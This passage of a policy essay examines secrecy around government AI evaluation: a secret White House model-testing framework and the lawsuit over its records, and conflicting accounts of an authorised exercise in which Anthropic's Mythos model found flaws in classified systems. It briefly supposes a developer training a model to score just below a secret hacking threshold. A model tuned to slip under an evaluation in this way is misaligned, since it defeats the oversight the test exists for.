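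Eichensehr (2020), a legal scholar, argues that international law should require public accusations to include enough evidence for others to crosscheck or corroborate them. She criticises the United States, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom for blocking such standards. Their reluctance is understandable because of the disclosure dilemma: proving a violation can reveal how the accuser discovered it. Her standard is still useful for AI because it depends on what the evidence lets others do rather than on how much evidence there is. A foreign institute could crosscheck the Corvid finding by repeating the harmless uplift trial, though nobody should do so by asking the model for another weapon plan.

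### The White House framework

The American government's secret framework for testing AI models is a harder case for these arguments, because even the rules are secret. The White House did not appear to have released the framework by early December 2026.

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Under the order, companies may choose to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that a classified benchmark of hacking ability determines which models count as "covered", and contrasts this with the public criteria in the EU's AI Act.

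The secret benchmark comes fairly close to meeting Thompson's condition. The order is public, so anyone can learn that the benchmark exists and that the NSA director applies it. There is also a good reason for secrecy, because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. But Congress never debated the arrangement, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

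The framework differs because it contains the terms on which companies hand over their models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order didn't classify the framework. An official defended keeping it private, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Unnamed sources have disclosed some of the framework's content. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the review, companies would have to limit their employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs. If the sources are right, the undisclosed material includes vague definitions, which would be embarrassing to publish but not hazardous.

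Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four agencies in September. According to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it sued because the executive branch can now influence which companies release products and which customers get them, while the public can't see the criteria or the legal basis. On 30 October the government answered that it would withhold all 60 pages of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of them. The last column below is a judgement about what officials could probably publish safely.

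| Record | Pages | Grounds for secrecy | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity law; privileged internal advice | Definitions, companies' duties and the stages of a review |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | Privileged internal advice | A short statement of the legal basis |
| 28 messages naming "trusted partners" with early access | 46 | National security; a cybersecurity law; confidential business information | The number of partners and how officials chose them |

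The third row is the easiest to defend, since a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest thieves. The first row is the hardest to defend, because the national security exemption covers only properly classified records and the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have been careless. They also claim that they can't separate any harmless passage from the rest of the seven pages, although they have already gone over the framework with companies at a meeting. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

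TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because tests related to national security could contain classified information. A Semafor columnist partly defends the secrecy. He agrees that it inspires little confidence, but thinks that "there isn't a ball to hide yet" because nobody can certify a model as safe. On his view, the reviews mainly give the government a head start on hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a reason to keep the test results secret but not the procedure, and publishing the procedure would do little harm if there is little to hide.

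Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts secrecy for details that could help an attacker, but finds no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it. This criticism is convincing. According to CBS News, the government and the companies also don't have to publish results or say who took part, so the public might never learn that a model had failed.

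Companies may not feel free to decline a voluntary scheme, because the government restricted Fable 5 only ten days after the president signed the order. This weakens the argument, which defenders could make, that a voluntary scheme needs less justification because it binds nobody.

Outside auditors could eventually provide some of the missing trust. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety, under the separate accord they signed with President Trump in September. But those auditors will examine the companies and won't check whether officials apply the secret framework fairly.

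### What did Mythos do in classified systems?

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said at a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. His source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. An unnamed official later told the Associated Press that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official said this didn't mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

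The two accounts agree that this was an exercise and that the model found serious weaknesses quickly, but they differ on whether it got in. That difference could decide whether the model crossed a red line on hacking ability, because a model can find a weakness without exploiting it. Rudd may have spoken loosely, Warner may have compressed what he heard, or the official may have been playing down a failure.

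Both accounts omit other facts that a breach finding would need. "Almost all" means little without the number of systems tested. Both accounts also leave out whether the testers started the model inside a protected network, how much they helped it, and which version they used.

The claim also changed as it spread. NDTV Profit's *Mythos Jitters* reported that the model had breached almost all of the NSA's own classified systems, which is not what Warner said. In IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, the defence editor of *The Economist* confirmed that he had quoted Warner accurately but said the line had lost crucial context on social media. Some people had mistaken an authorised test for an attack. Readers had no official text to compare these versions against.

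A reader therefore has good reason to believe that Mythos found flaws in some sensitive systems, but little reason to believe that it broke into nearly all of them. Wide acceptance of the second claim doesn't add to the evidence, because the reports all trace back to one conversation between a general and a senator. Everyone involved also had an interest in how the story was told. Warner was arguing for faster testing of new models, Anthropic sells a model whose reputation depends on how capable it is, and officials had weak defences to explain.

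Naming the affected systems would help attackers until someone repairs the flaws, so the government has a real reason for secrecy. The same secrecy also spares it embarrassment. President Obama's 2009 order on classification forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can't tell from the government's silence which motive it has. The NSA could have published a few sentences, signed by a named official, stating how many systems the testers tried, how many the model entered, what access it started with and how much human help it had.
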